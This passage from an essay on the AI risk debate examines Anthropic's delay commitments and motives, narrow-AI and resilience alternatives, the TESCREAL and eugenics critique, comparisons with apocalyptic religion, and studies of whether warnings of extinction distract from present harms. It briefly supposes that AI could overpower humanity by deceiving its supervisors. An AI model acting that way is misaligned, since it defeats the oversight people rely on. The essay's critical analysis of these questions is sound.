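| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay had even less effect, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the company can train a better AI once the training run starts. Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because a six-week delay can hurt a company considerably in a close race and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

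Their larger disagreement is about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small", and in September he thought an extra year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks reaching a very small risk would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and resume only if China seems determined to race regardless.

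Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. Only the second reason depends directly on utopian hopes. His own figures cast doubt on the first, however. He says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, less than the year or two he wants. Stricter export controls on chips, which he supports, might lengthen the lead. If they don't, his plan also needs an agreement with China, and he would have to be more optimistic about diplomacy than he was in January.

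### Belief and commercial interest

Anthropic's critics often attribute its conduct to money. In June 2026, the climate reporter Kate Aronoff argued in The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* that Amodei, like every chief executive, wants to write his own rules. According to CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*, the company's filing for its public offering described AI's benefits in the warm terms that investors expect.

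Commercial motives alone don't easily explain the timing of Amodei's beliefs. He was working on AI risk by 2016, and Anthropic had no product to advertise in 2022, when he wrote his memo about a 20 to 30 percent chance of disaster. The motives behind his proposals for regulation are less clear. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would let the government block a company's models, which is more than a firm seeking light rules would normally request. But large companies can afford auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones can, so such a law might also protect Anthropic's position.

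Other evidence fits both motives equally well. Anthropic made METR remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company worried about a race would do this, and so would one protecting trade secrets. The withdrawal of the pause commitment is just as ambiguous, since a believer would think it foolish to keep a commitment that hands the lead to a less careful rival, and an investor would object to the expense.

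Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. The training delay is one, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. These actions suggest that the beliefs are sincere. They don't show what the company would do if safety required it to fall a year behind. Shareholders now have a say in that decision.

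The contrast between belief and money leaves out another motive. Häggström thinks Amodei is driven more by "glory and ambition" than by commerce. A former employee quoted in the Washington Post report described a view at the company that because Anthropic acts responsibly, "it's responsible to acquire more power". According to Fortune (2026), Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would be as responsible.

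The hope influences conduct most in the race to build superintelligence. If superintelligence will determine whether the future is wonderful or lost, it matters enormously who builds it, and people who trust their own intentions have a strong moral reason to want to be first. A person without such hopes might still want to get rich from AI, but would find it harder to see winning as a duty. Sincere people at a rival company can reason the same way, so sincerity does little to slow the race. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

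### What lies between utopia and extinction

Nearly all the policies so far treat superintelligence as the event that matters, to be reached carefully, quickly or after a very long time. Some critics think this leaves out the most sensible options. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities.

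Kapoor and his colleagues accept that AI may come to automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. One reason is what they call a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable results and how it performs on open-ended ones. METR's finding is as consistent with this view as with Amodei's, because it concerned well-specified tasks. They recommend reforming institutions, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or a misaligned AI.

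Buterin would agree with much of this, although he expects more from AI. Resilience is also a good policy for people who are unsure which forecast is right. But if a superintelligence arrived, resilience would be a poor substitute for control, because measures that help a society absorb accidents may not work against an adversary that plans around them. The advice therefore depends on the claim that institutions rather than capabilities will set the pace. An AI able to do most work without people would severely test that claim.

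Another middle course is to build AI only for particular purposes. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an independent AI research institute, argued for this with Torres in a 2024 article in the journal First Monday. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical scanner because they know what it is for and the conditions in which it has to work. Nobody can specify those conditions for a machine that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can establish that it is safe. The usual example of a system built for one purpose is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It has been very useful to biologists and has no goals of its own.

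People with transhumanist hopes can support this too. Eric Drexler, the former Extropian, proposed in 2019 that AI might develop as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task. Together they could do whatever a superintelligence could, including research on ageing, without anyone building a single agent with long-term plans. If he is right, people see a choice between utopia and extinction partly because they imagine AI as one very powerful mind.

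The usual reply is that competition will keep developers from stopping there. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in 2016 that "tool" AIs tend to lose to agents. A system that chooses its own actions can gather the information it needs and finish a job without a person approving each step, so businesses and armies will prefer it. The history of Anthropic's pause commitment gives this reply some support, because a company that cared about safety more than most decided it could not keep its promise while others were not bound by one.

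People can build narrow AI systems despite competition, and these systems are already useful and profitable. But competition makes it hard to ensure that people build *only* narrow systems. Governments would need rules, inspectors and some way of dealing with countries that refuse. This middle course, which allows narrow AI but bans superintelligence, would therefore require much of the enforcement that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for. It might be easier to sustain, because a society that already had AI-designed medicines would feel less deprived by the ban. Countries have also mostly kept to limits on human cloning, though the military and economic rewards for breaking those limits are far smaller than they would be for superintelligence.

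The claim that competition closes off these options is a prediction, and people can dispute it with evidence about enforcement, profits and the behaviour of states. A separate objection is that a world of capable, limited AI would fall short of what humanity might become. People who are worried only about competition should welcome any discovery that makes such a world easier to maintain. Those who hold the second objection may accept it for a century, but not permanently.

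## The charge that the movement descends from eugenics or resembles a religion

Anyone who thinks a world of narrow AI would fall short of humanity's potential is ranking some kinds of life above others. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), which also contains their case for narrow AI, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that this ranking has an ugly history, and they trace the race to build AGI back to the British and American eugenics movement. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven movements they group together: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that a Singularity is coming), cosmism (the hope that posthumans and AI will spread through space and remake it), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

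Torres and several other critics also compare the AI risk community to an apocalyptic religion. Both comparisons affect whom people believe. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), a paper on the dispute between AI ethics and AI alignment researchers, reports that some on the ethics side think the influence of these movements undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research.

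### From Galton to the Extropians

Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. Gebru and Torres divide the eugenics that followed into two waves, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In the first, which declined in the 1970s, eugenicists encouraged people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and tried to stop the "unfit" from having any. The second began in the 1990s, when advances in genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation.

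The first wave of eugenics did terrible harm. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 until 1979, and Nazi Germany took its programme as a model, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online guide to the article. Many eugenicists were also utopians. Galton, for example, wrote a novel about an ideal society whose citizens had to pass mental tests before they could have children.

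The biologist Julian Huxley is a link between eugenics and transhumanism. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay about the human species transcending itself, and he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Seen & Unseen, a Christian magazine, points out that he kept promoting eugenics after the Second World War. He was a leading figure at a 1962 London symposium on how biological research might enhance or destroy human life. Transhumanists have not hidden the connection, and Bostrom's own history of transhumanism quotes Huxley.

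A common ancestor like Huxley proves little, though. He was also the first director-general of UNESCO, a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund and the first president of the British Humanist Association, and his involvement doesn't make wildlife conservation a eugenic project. Before 1940 eugenics attracted socialists, liberals, feminists and conservatives. The economist John Maynard Keynes was a director of the Eugenics Society, so one could draw a similar line from Galton to modern economic policy. About thirty years separate Huxley's essay from the Extropians, who owed at least as much to libertarian politics and science fiction. Effective altruism, which began with a focus on poverty and neglected disease, has an even weaker connection.

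### What transhumanists wrote about intelligence and race

The charge therefore depends mainly on whether eugenic attitudes survived in the later movements. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres say that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism did survive. They cite leading figures' writings as evidence.

One piece of evidence for the eugenics charge is the entry on "dysgenic pressures" in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. Eugenicists used the term for their worry that less able people were having more children than abler people. Bostrom classed this as a possible "crunch", his term for a permanent failure to reach posthumanity. He noted that intellectual achievement was correlated with having fewer children in some places, and he imagined a species that slowly became more fertile and less intelligent.

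Bostrom then gave reasons not to worry. IQ scores had risen steeply over the previous century, parents would soon be able to choose genes for their children, and natural selection works so slowly that other developments would make the problem irrelevant. He feared "dysgenic pressures" much less than their place in the same list as nuclear war suggests. But he took the worry seriously enough to list it, he described it in eugenicist vocabulary, and one of his reassurances was that better technology would achieve what the eugenicists had wanted.

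The other main piece of evidence, and the worse one, is an email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student at the London School of Economics. *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (Torres, 2023) describes how Torres came across it. Bostrom sent the email to the Extropians' mailing list during a discussion of how bluntly people should speak. As an example, he wrote that black people are more stupid than white people, and added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He used a racial slur to show what he thought most listeners would hear.

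In January 2023 Bostrom learned that somebody was likely to publish the email, and he posted an apology first. He repudiated the email completely, called the slur repulsive, and said he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it. He also wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term. He said he would leave it to people who knew more to debate whether genes contribute to differences between groups. Many readers thought this failed to retract the email's central claim. Oxford investigated, and according to Bostrom the university told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

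The email is good evidence of what one founder of the field believed at 23. Globaia mentions other messages to the list from 1996 in which leading members ranked races by intelligence, and some in which members worried that journalists would call transhumanists "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". None of this is much evidence of what someone who came to AI safety from machine learning twenty-five years later believes.

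In a more recent example, Carla Zoe Cremer, who had left the effective altruism movement, wrote in 2023 that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a way of scoring people called PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". People could earn points for IQ only if it was above 120, and they lost points for an IQ of 100. Those who worked on AI scored highest, while those who worked on poverty or climate change scored low. The score was meant to measure how useful someone might be, not how much their life matters, and many employers select for ability. Even so, it is uncomfortable that an organisation devoted to helping everyone impartially tested a scale that took points away for an average IQ.

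Gebru and Torres connect this interest in IQ to AGI. According to Globaia, contributors to the first book on AGI, published in 2007, said that "general intelligence" was an unpopular subject because of the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that discussed racial differences in IQ. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics had signed in response to the same controversy.

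The argument that AI could overpower humanity requires only that some machines could become much better than people at achieving goals, including by inventing weapons or deceiving their supervisors. It does not depend on whether IQ tests measure anything important in humans, or on whether scores differ between groups for any reason. But the idea that greater intelligence makes a life more valuable does matter for successionism, the view that superior machines should replace us. Someone who ranks human lives by intellect has little reason to stop when the most intelligent being is an AI. The evidence about attitudes therefore weighs more against successionism than against warnings of disaster.

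### Coerced breeding and free choice

James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of the TESCREAL argument in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023). They defend a left-wing transhumanism in which governments would regulate new technologies and share the benefits. This tradition is older than the Extropians. In the 1920s, the left-wing British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal imagined artificial wombs and engineered bodies.

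On this defence, the most important difference is that eugenicists used state power to control other people's bodies and breeding, while transhumanists leave such decisions to the individual under their principle of morphological freedom. Bostrom's transhumanist FAQ condemned both the coercion and the racial assumptions of the eugenics movement.

Gebru and Torres use this difference to help define the second wave, so the dispute is partly about whether the word "eugenics" should cover voluntary improvement. If it does, it also covers the Tay–Sachs screening that Jewish communities organised for themselves. Few people object to that screening, which has spared many families the death of a small child. The word gets its moral force from the sterilisations, so it loses some of that force if its definition includes voluntary screening.

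But coercion was only part of what was wrong with eugenics. Eugenicists also relied on bad science about race and class and regarded some people as worth less than others, and someone could give up coercion while keeping both. Choice can also be less free than it sounds. The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu, who edited a book on human enhancement with Bostrom, has argued that parents have a moral obligation to select the child they expect will have the best life. He does not want the law to enforce this, but parents who hear that they ought to choose a cleverer embryo, in a society that rewards cleverness, are under some pressure. Disabled people may also reasonably ask what the advice implies about them.

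Hughes and Sennesh's distinction refutes the suggestion that transhumanists want a eugenics program like California's, but not the complaint that some of them still judge people by a scale that eugenicists invented.

### One movement or several

Gebru and Torres also point to recurring people and donors. Some of these connections are closer than those among the early mailing lists. Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who had taken part in Extropian circles, co-edited the 2007 book that brought "artificial general intelligence" into use, and Shane Legg, who suggested the term, later co-founded DeepMind. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. Anthropic raised $704 million in its first year or so, $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

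Other connections are much looser. Globaia lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Elon Musk's company, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. Donors can also fund people who disagree with each other, and an investor with a stake in an AI company may simply want a profit.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts that the acronym can help outsiders see assumptions shared by people who otherwise disagree. Brennan compares this to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats, though they seem to agree on nothing, both want citizens to choose their leaders and criticise them freely. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen likewise disagree about almost everything to do with AI policy, yet both take for granted that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future,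 and that intelligence from Earth should spread across the stars. Andreessen described himself as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter for a while, as Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* notes.

Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted all of them. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. Hughes and Sennesh go further and call the bundle a conspiracy theory that groups together people with incompatible principles. That seems unfair to the article, because Gebru and Torres do not allege a secret plan. As Jaiswal reports, they concede that many people building AGI do not hold these views, but they claim that the ideologies still drive the race to build it.

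This causal claim is harder to establish than the overlap. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic drew money and ideas from these circles, so the race would probably have started differently without those circles. But computer scientists were proposing machines with the most advanced human abilities in 1955, long before anyone called themselves an Extropian. The Chinese company DeepSeek also says it is aiming for AGI, and the mailing lists are not known to have influenced it. By 2026 the commercial and military reasons to build such systems are strong enough to keep the race going by themselves.

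Much of Brennan's essay is about what longtermists do in practice. Torres objects to their thought experiments, such as whether a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify many deaths. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely argue about repugnant cases, and that longtermists mostly treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve. Most longtermists stop following an argument at some point, which they call "getting off the crazy train", though Brennan admits that nobody can explain very well why they stopped where they did. The actions Torres lists as extreme include fundraising, advising governments and coaching people to talk to journalists, which all movements do.

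Brennan also argues that the dispute over priorities is about facts. Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause human extinction. Someone who cared enormously about future generations and saw no larger danger should consider banning aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for this because they think AI is more dangerous. "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it," Brennan writes. This goes too far, because views on banning or delaying AI depend on values as well as probabilities. Brennan also says little about eugenics and leaves the evidence about race and intelligence to other critics.

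### Machines with no defined purpose

Gebru and Torres's last argument, which underlies their support for narrow AI, is that nobody can properly test an all-purpose machine. The definitions of AGI that Globaia collects from their article illustrate the difficulty. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Goertzel and his co-editor wanted a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. Another pioneer wanted one with the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person. A system could easily satisfy one of these definitions and fail the others, so an engineer testing for AGI would first have to choose which definition to use.

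One of their examples of the consequences is Galactica, which Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism.

Developers can answer that they test general systems for particular uses and dangers, much as medical schools qualify doctors without foreseeing every patient. But examiners know a lot about how human doctors think and what mistakes they make, whereas an AI that passes the same examination may fail in ways nobody thought to check. The objection is a good one, and it has become more pressing as companies let AI systems act on their own.

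Gebru and Torres argue that a machine without a defined purpose is hard to test. That argument does not depend on whether the movement descends from Galton's eugenics, so readers who reject all the article's claims about eugenics can still accept it. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom Gebru and Torres would place inside the bundle, want to ban superintelligence for the related reason that nobody can check in advance what such a system will do.

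### The likeness to apocalyptic religion

In a 2008 article and a later book, both called *Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared popular robotics books with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The ancient writers felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one, in which the faithful would have glorified bodies. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil felt confined by biology and expected machines to free them from it. In their version, evolution and accelerating technology take the role of God.

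Geraci was writing about optimists, but Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, extends his comparison to people who fear AI. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres call utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin" because the same machine brings either paradise or doom. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a project page for the article, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, also recommends an essay in which Torres calls longtermism a "disturbing secular religion".

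Some of the likenesses to religion are hard to deny. One is that the predicted event is always near. Yudkowsky once predicted the Singularity for 2025, and in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025), who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, observes that researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. He argues that such a date is close enough to justify huge investment but distant enough to put off accountability. He also compares the work of the early theorists of superintelligence to medieval theology, brilliant and intricate but cut off from real AI systems, though he grants that they clarified questions about control that later proved useful.

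People also tend to talk about total outcomes, such as the end of death or human extinction, and much less often about a world that is somewhat better in some ways and worse in others.

Some critics also accuse the movement of believing in a chosen few. Stock (2026), in *The cult of AI armageddon*, writes that many effective altruists think their high IQs and superior moral reasoning make them uniquely able to prevent disaster, and that their broadly utilitarian ethics permits an occasional lie for the greater good. *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the fear of apocalypse spurs these people to build AGI first, and that the humanity they promise to liberate in practice excludes Black and other marginalised people. The political scientist Henry Farrell recalls that two centuries ago Henri de Saint-Simon proposed a religion of progress, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and an "elect of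 humanity" to direct it. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Farrell compares the battle between accelerationists and people who fear doom to a religious schism.

Dario Amodei has criticised the same tendency from the inside. In "Machines of Loving Grace" he complained that some AI company leaders and people who warn about risk talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He repeated the point in 2026, when he warned against quasi-religious "doomerism". He may not be the best judge of who is free of this tendency, since his own employees joke about his "Vision Quests".

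However, the critics disagree about what is wrong. Stock mentions a suspicion that warnings about misaligned AI are a deliberate deception, and O'Sullivan writes that "it is about profit". Both accusations conflict with the comparison to religion, which implies that the people giving the warnings believe them. We would expect executives who sincerely believe to make sacrifices for the cause and perhaps act recklessly in its name, and executives who only want money to stop giving warnings whenever doing so becomes expensive. Jacob Coxon's decision to leave Anthropic over safety fits belief much better than greed. Individual companies may contain both sorts of people, but critics need different evidence for each accusation.

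The movement also differs from religion. Believers in an ancient apocalypse expected God to save the righteous, but Yudkowsky expects no such rescue. If he is right, a superintelligence will kill the people who foresaw the danger along with everyone else.

People in the AI risk community also make forecasts that can fail. Forecasters of AI progress have revised their published dates in both directions, and Yudkowsky publicly abandoned the central belief of his youth. By contrast, when Christ did not return on 22 October 1844 as William Miller's followers in the United States expected, some of them decided that the date had marked an event in heaven, which nobody on Earth could check. AI progress since O'Sullivan wrote has also weakened his complaint that the predicted dates never get closer.

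This defence works better for forecasts of AI's capabilities than for forecasts of doom. No test of present systems could refute the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because people who believe it can always say that these systems are still too weak. The comparison to prophecy is fair here, and it applies equally to people who are certain that a superintelligence would be kind.

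Brennan doesn't mind the comparison to religion. Atheists have looked for meaning and hope in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and if working together for a better world makes something a religion, Brennan is "all for religion". This responds to the mockery but not to the worry that people who expect paradise will excuse too much in trying to reach it.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

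Thelot infers that warnings about AI, because they resemble older apocalyptic warnings, matter less for policy and are more interesting as expressions of ancient anxieties. Critics who call alignment research illegitimate because of its alleged roots in eugenics reason the same way. In both cases, someone concludes that a belief is probably false because of where it came from or what it resembles.

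A calculation with invented numbers shows the limits of such reasoning. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and then a group of specialists warns you about it. If they would give the warning with 90% probability when the danger is real and 30% when it is not, your estimate should rise to 25%. Now suppose you discover that their upbringing made them expect the end of the world, so they would have given the warning with 90% probability either way. Their warning is then worthless as evidence, and your estimate should return to 10%, not fall to zero. It should drop below 10% only if the specialists were more likely to give the warning when the danger is not real than when it is.

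A suspicious origin can make someone's testimony worthless as evidence, but it can't refute their claim or weaken any argument they gave for it. Leo Szilard worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a year after reading *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the old order and a world government builds a utopia on the ruins. Wells was sympathetic to eugenics, and his plot is as apocalyptic as anything in Kurzweil, but Szilard's physics was correct. Galton developed the statistical concept of correlation while studying heredity, and scientists who detest his politics still use it.

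Prophecies of the end of the world have always failed, which is some reason to start with a very low estimate for the next one. But nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so we would see a perfect record of failure in any case. The estimate also depends on which predictions we count. Warnings about AI look hopeless when grouped with Miller's prophecy and more credible when grouped with scientists' warnings about nuclear weapons or the ozone layer. To decide which group they belong to, we have to examine the reasons people give for them, which the comparison with religion was meant to make unnecessary.

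A movement's origins matter more when its estimates rest on judgement and other people can't check the reasoning. Nobody can measure the chance that a superintelligence would turn against its makers. When Yudkowsky says it is close to certain, listeners who can't follow his argument are relying on his judgement, and they can reasonably ask what shaped it. They can also look for similar worries among people outside transhumanism, such as Norbert Wiener and many AI researchers, whose agreement is stronger evidence than another endorsement from within the movement.

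The same standard applies to the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Torres and Gebru's own rhetoric about millenarianism echoes theological and ideological debates from the first half of the twentieth century. Brennan observes that Torres has called for a complete halt to technological innovation, and asks what would happen to premature babies and others who need machines to survive. These objections may be good reasons to reject Torres's vision of the future, but they don't show whether Bostrom wrote the email or whether anyone can test an AGI.

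Facts about people become directly relevant when those people ask for trust or power. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) traces salvation stories and race science among rationalists, and says this history matters now because former members are asking the public to trust them on AI. A reader can check an argument for regulating AI without trusting its author. But if a company wants to decide for itself when a superintelligence is safe to release and what it should value, outsiders have good reason to ask whether the company's leaders think cleverer lives are worth more, and what they would excuse to bring about a utopia.

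## Present harms, public preferences and consent

Other people would bear most of the risk that the leaders of AI companies would accept to reach a utopia. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp objected to this in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their paper *Democratising Risk* argued that a small group with unusual values was deciding for everyone what counts as a catastrophe and which risks are worth taking to avoid one.

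### The techno-utopian approach

According to Cremer and Kemp, Bostrom and others founded the study of existential risk on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarians want to maximize the total amount of well-being, so they count creating a happy person as a gain. Strong longtermists hold that in some situations we should choose whatever is best for the far future, even when that is worse for people alive today.

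Someone who accepts all three will think that a technologically mature future could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that there is an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure, by exceptional measures if necessary. Cremer and Kemp call this an "ideal type", meaning that individual writers hold it to varying degrees, just as countries can be more or less capitalist.

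Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold these views, not that the views are false. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6% favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. This shows that the association was unrepresentative, but the survey did not measure how many outsiders agreed with it. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knew.

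Cremer and Kemp's best evidence that techno-utopian values affect policy is that researchers on existential risk were often willing to stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but seldom proposed stopping AI, which Ord considered the largest danger. They suspected that this was because the researchers wanted AI, which is central to the techno-utopian future in a way the virus experiments are not, rather than because stopping it was impractical. The challenge was fair in 2021, but it is weaker now that Yudkowsky and Soares, who want much of the same future, are calling for a worldwide ban.

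Cremer and Kemp also fear what people might do to prevent extinction. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considered the possibility that an invention could let almost anyone devastate civilisation. He described one protection in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials would monitor the tags with the help of AI. He was discussing a hypothetical world, but he published in a policy journal and included a box of policy implications. Cremer and Kemp point out that governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency. For example, the threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack.

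They think techno-utopians have created a dilemma for themselves. Developing every dangerous technology may require a surveillance state, but permanently giving up development would also be an existential catastrophe by the techno-utopians' own definition.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their values openly and to learn from the study of natural disasters, which considers how exposed and vulnerable a society is as well as what might hit it. They also want the field to recruit people from more countries, disciplines and beliefs. Most importantly, they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to debate the field's recommendations, and a wider public to approve them before they become policy. They reject Ord's proposal in *The Precipice* to make humanity safe first and leave questions about values to a "long reflection" afterwards, arguing that people can't decide which risks to reduce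 without some view of which futures are worth protecting.

They also expect democracy to give more accurate answers. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page showing that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of individually more able people. Diversity helps when people make different mistakes, so it helps less with a question as unfamiliar as how a superintelligence would behave, where most people might make the same mistake.

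### Fearing AI without the three commitments

A common reply is that people can fear extinction without being techno-utopians. A commenter on the forum post announcing *Democratising Risk* imagined someone who wants eight billion unenhanced humans to live happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and who gives future generations 1% of the weight of the present one. If each person lives for 80 years, that future contains ten trillion people. At 1% each, they count for as much as 100 billion present people, about twelve times the current population. This person would put a very high priority on preventing extinction.

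Häggström does not appeal to future generations at all when he argues about AI. He still sees merit in longtermism but has come to consider it an "impractical detour" in these arguments, because the people in danger include his readers and their families. Cremer herself said that "of course" people should work on existential risk, and she called herself and Kemp longtermists, though probably not of the techno-utopian kind.

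The reply refutes the claim that fear of AI depends on transhumanist values. It does less to answer Cremer and Kemp's complaint about policy. The commenter's imaginary person would agree with Bostrom about preventing extinction, but would have no reason to see a permanent ban on superintelligence as a disaster, because what they want is eight billion unenhanced humans living happily on Earth.

Another commenter found it hard to reconcile Cremer and Kemp's interest in stopping technologies with their suspicion of global governance. The United States, China and Russia would be unlikely to all give up a military advantage without enforcement. Cremer and Kemp's example of successful restraint is the 1976 convention against using weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research. The convention shows that such agreements are possible, but weather modification never had nearly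 as much military potential as advanced AI does.

Cremer also wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication because they feared losing money from effective altruist funders. Commenters speaking for Open Philanthropy and EA Funds replied that they welcomed such criticism. Both accounts may be true, since researchers who depend on a few donors may censor themselves without being asked.

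### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object more to the attention that warnings of extinction receive than to the values behind them. In 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this passage. The present risks include biased decisions, misinformation, fake pornography and lost jobs. If the editors were right, one would expect people who hear about extinction to worry less about these risks.

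Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in topic.

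Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

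| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 scale | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

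Six of the seven changes go against the distraction claim, though only one of them is clearly more than chance. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which would be some evidence of distraction if it had also appeared in the larger third one. In every group of the third experiment, people also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

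A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, took the result as evidence for the general claim in its title. Hoes made a more modest claim in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Her caution is right, because five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. People can also rate every danger highly, whereas a foundation with $10 million can spend each dollar only once, and a parliament has time for only a few bills on AI. An experiment on attitudes therefore can't show whether warnings of extinction changed funding or legislation. To find out, researchers would have to compare budgets, hearings and laws with what would probably have happened without the warnings.

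Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, come closer to this question. They reconstruct the distraction argument from articles and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation.
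3. It helps companies steer public debate towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from present harms.

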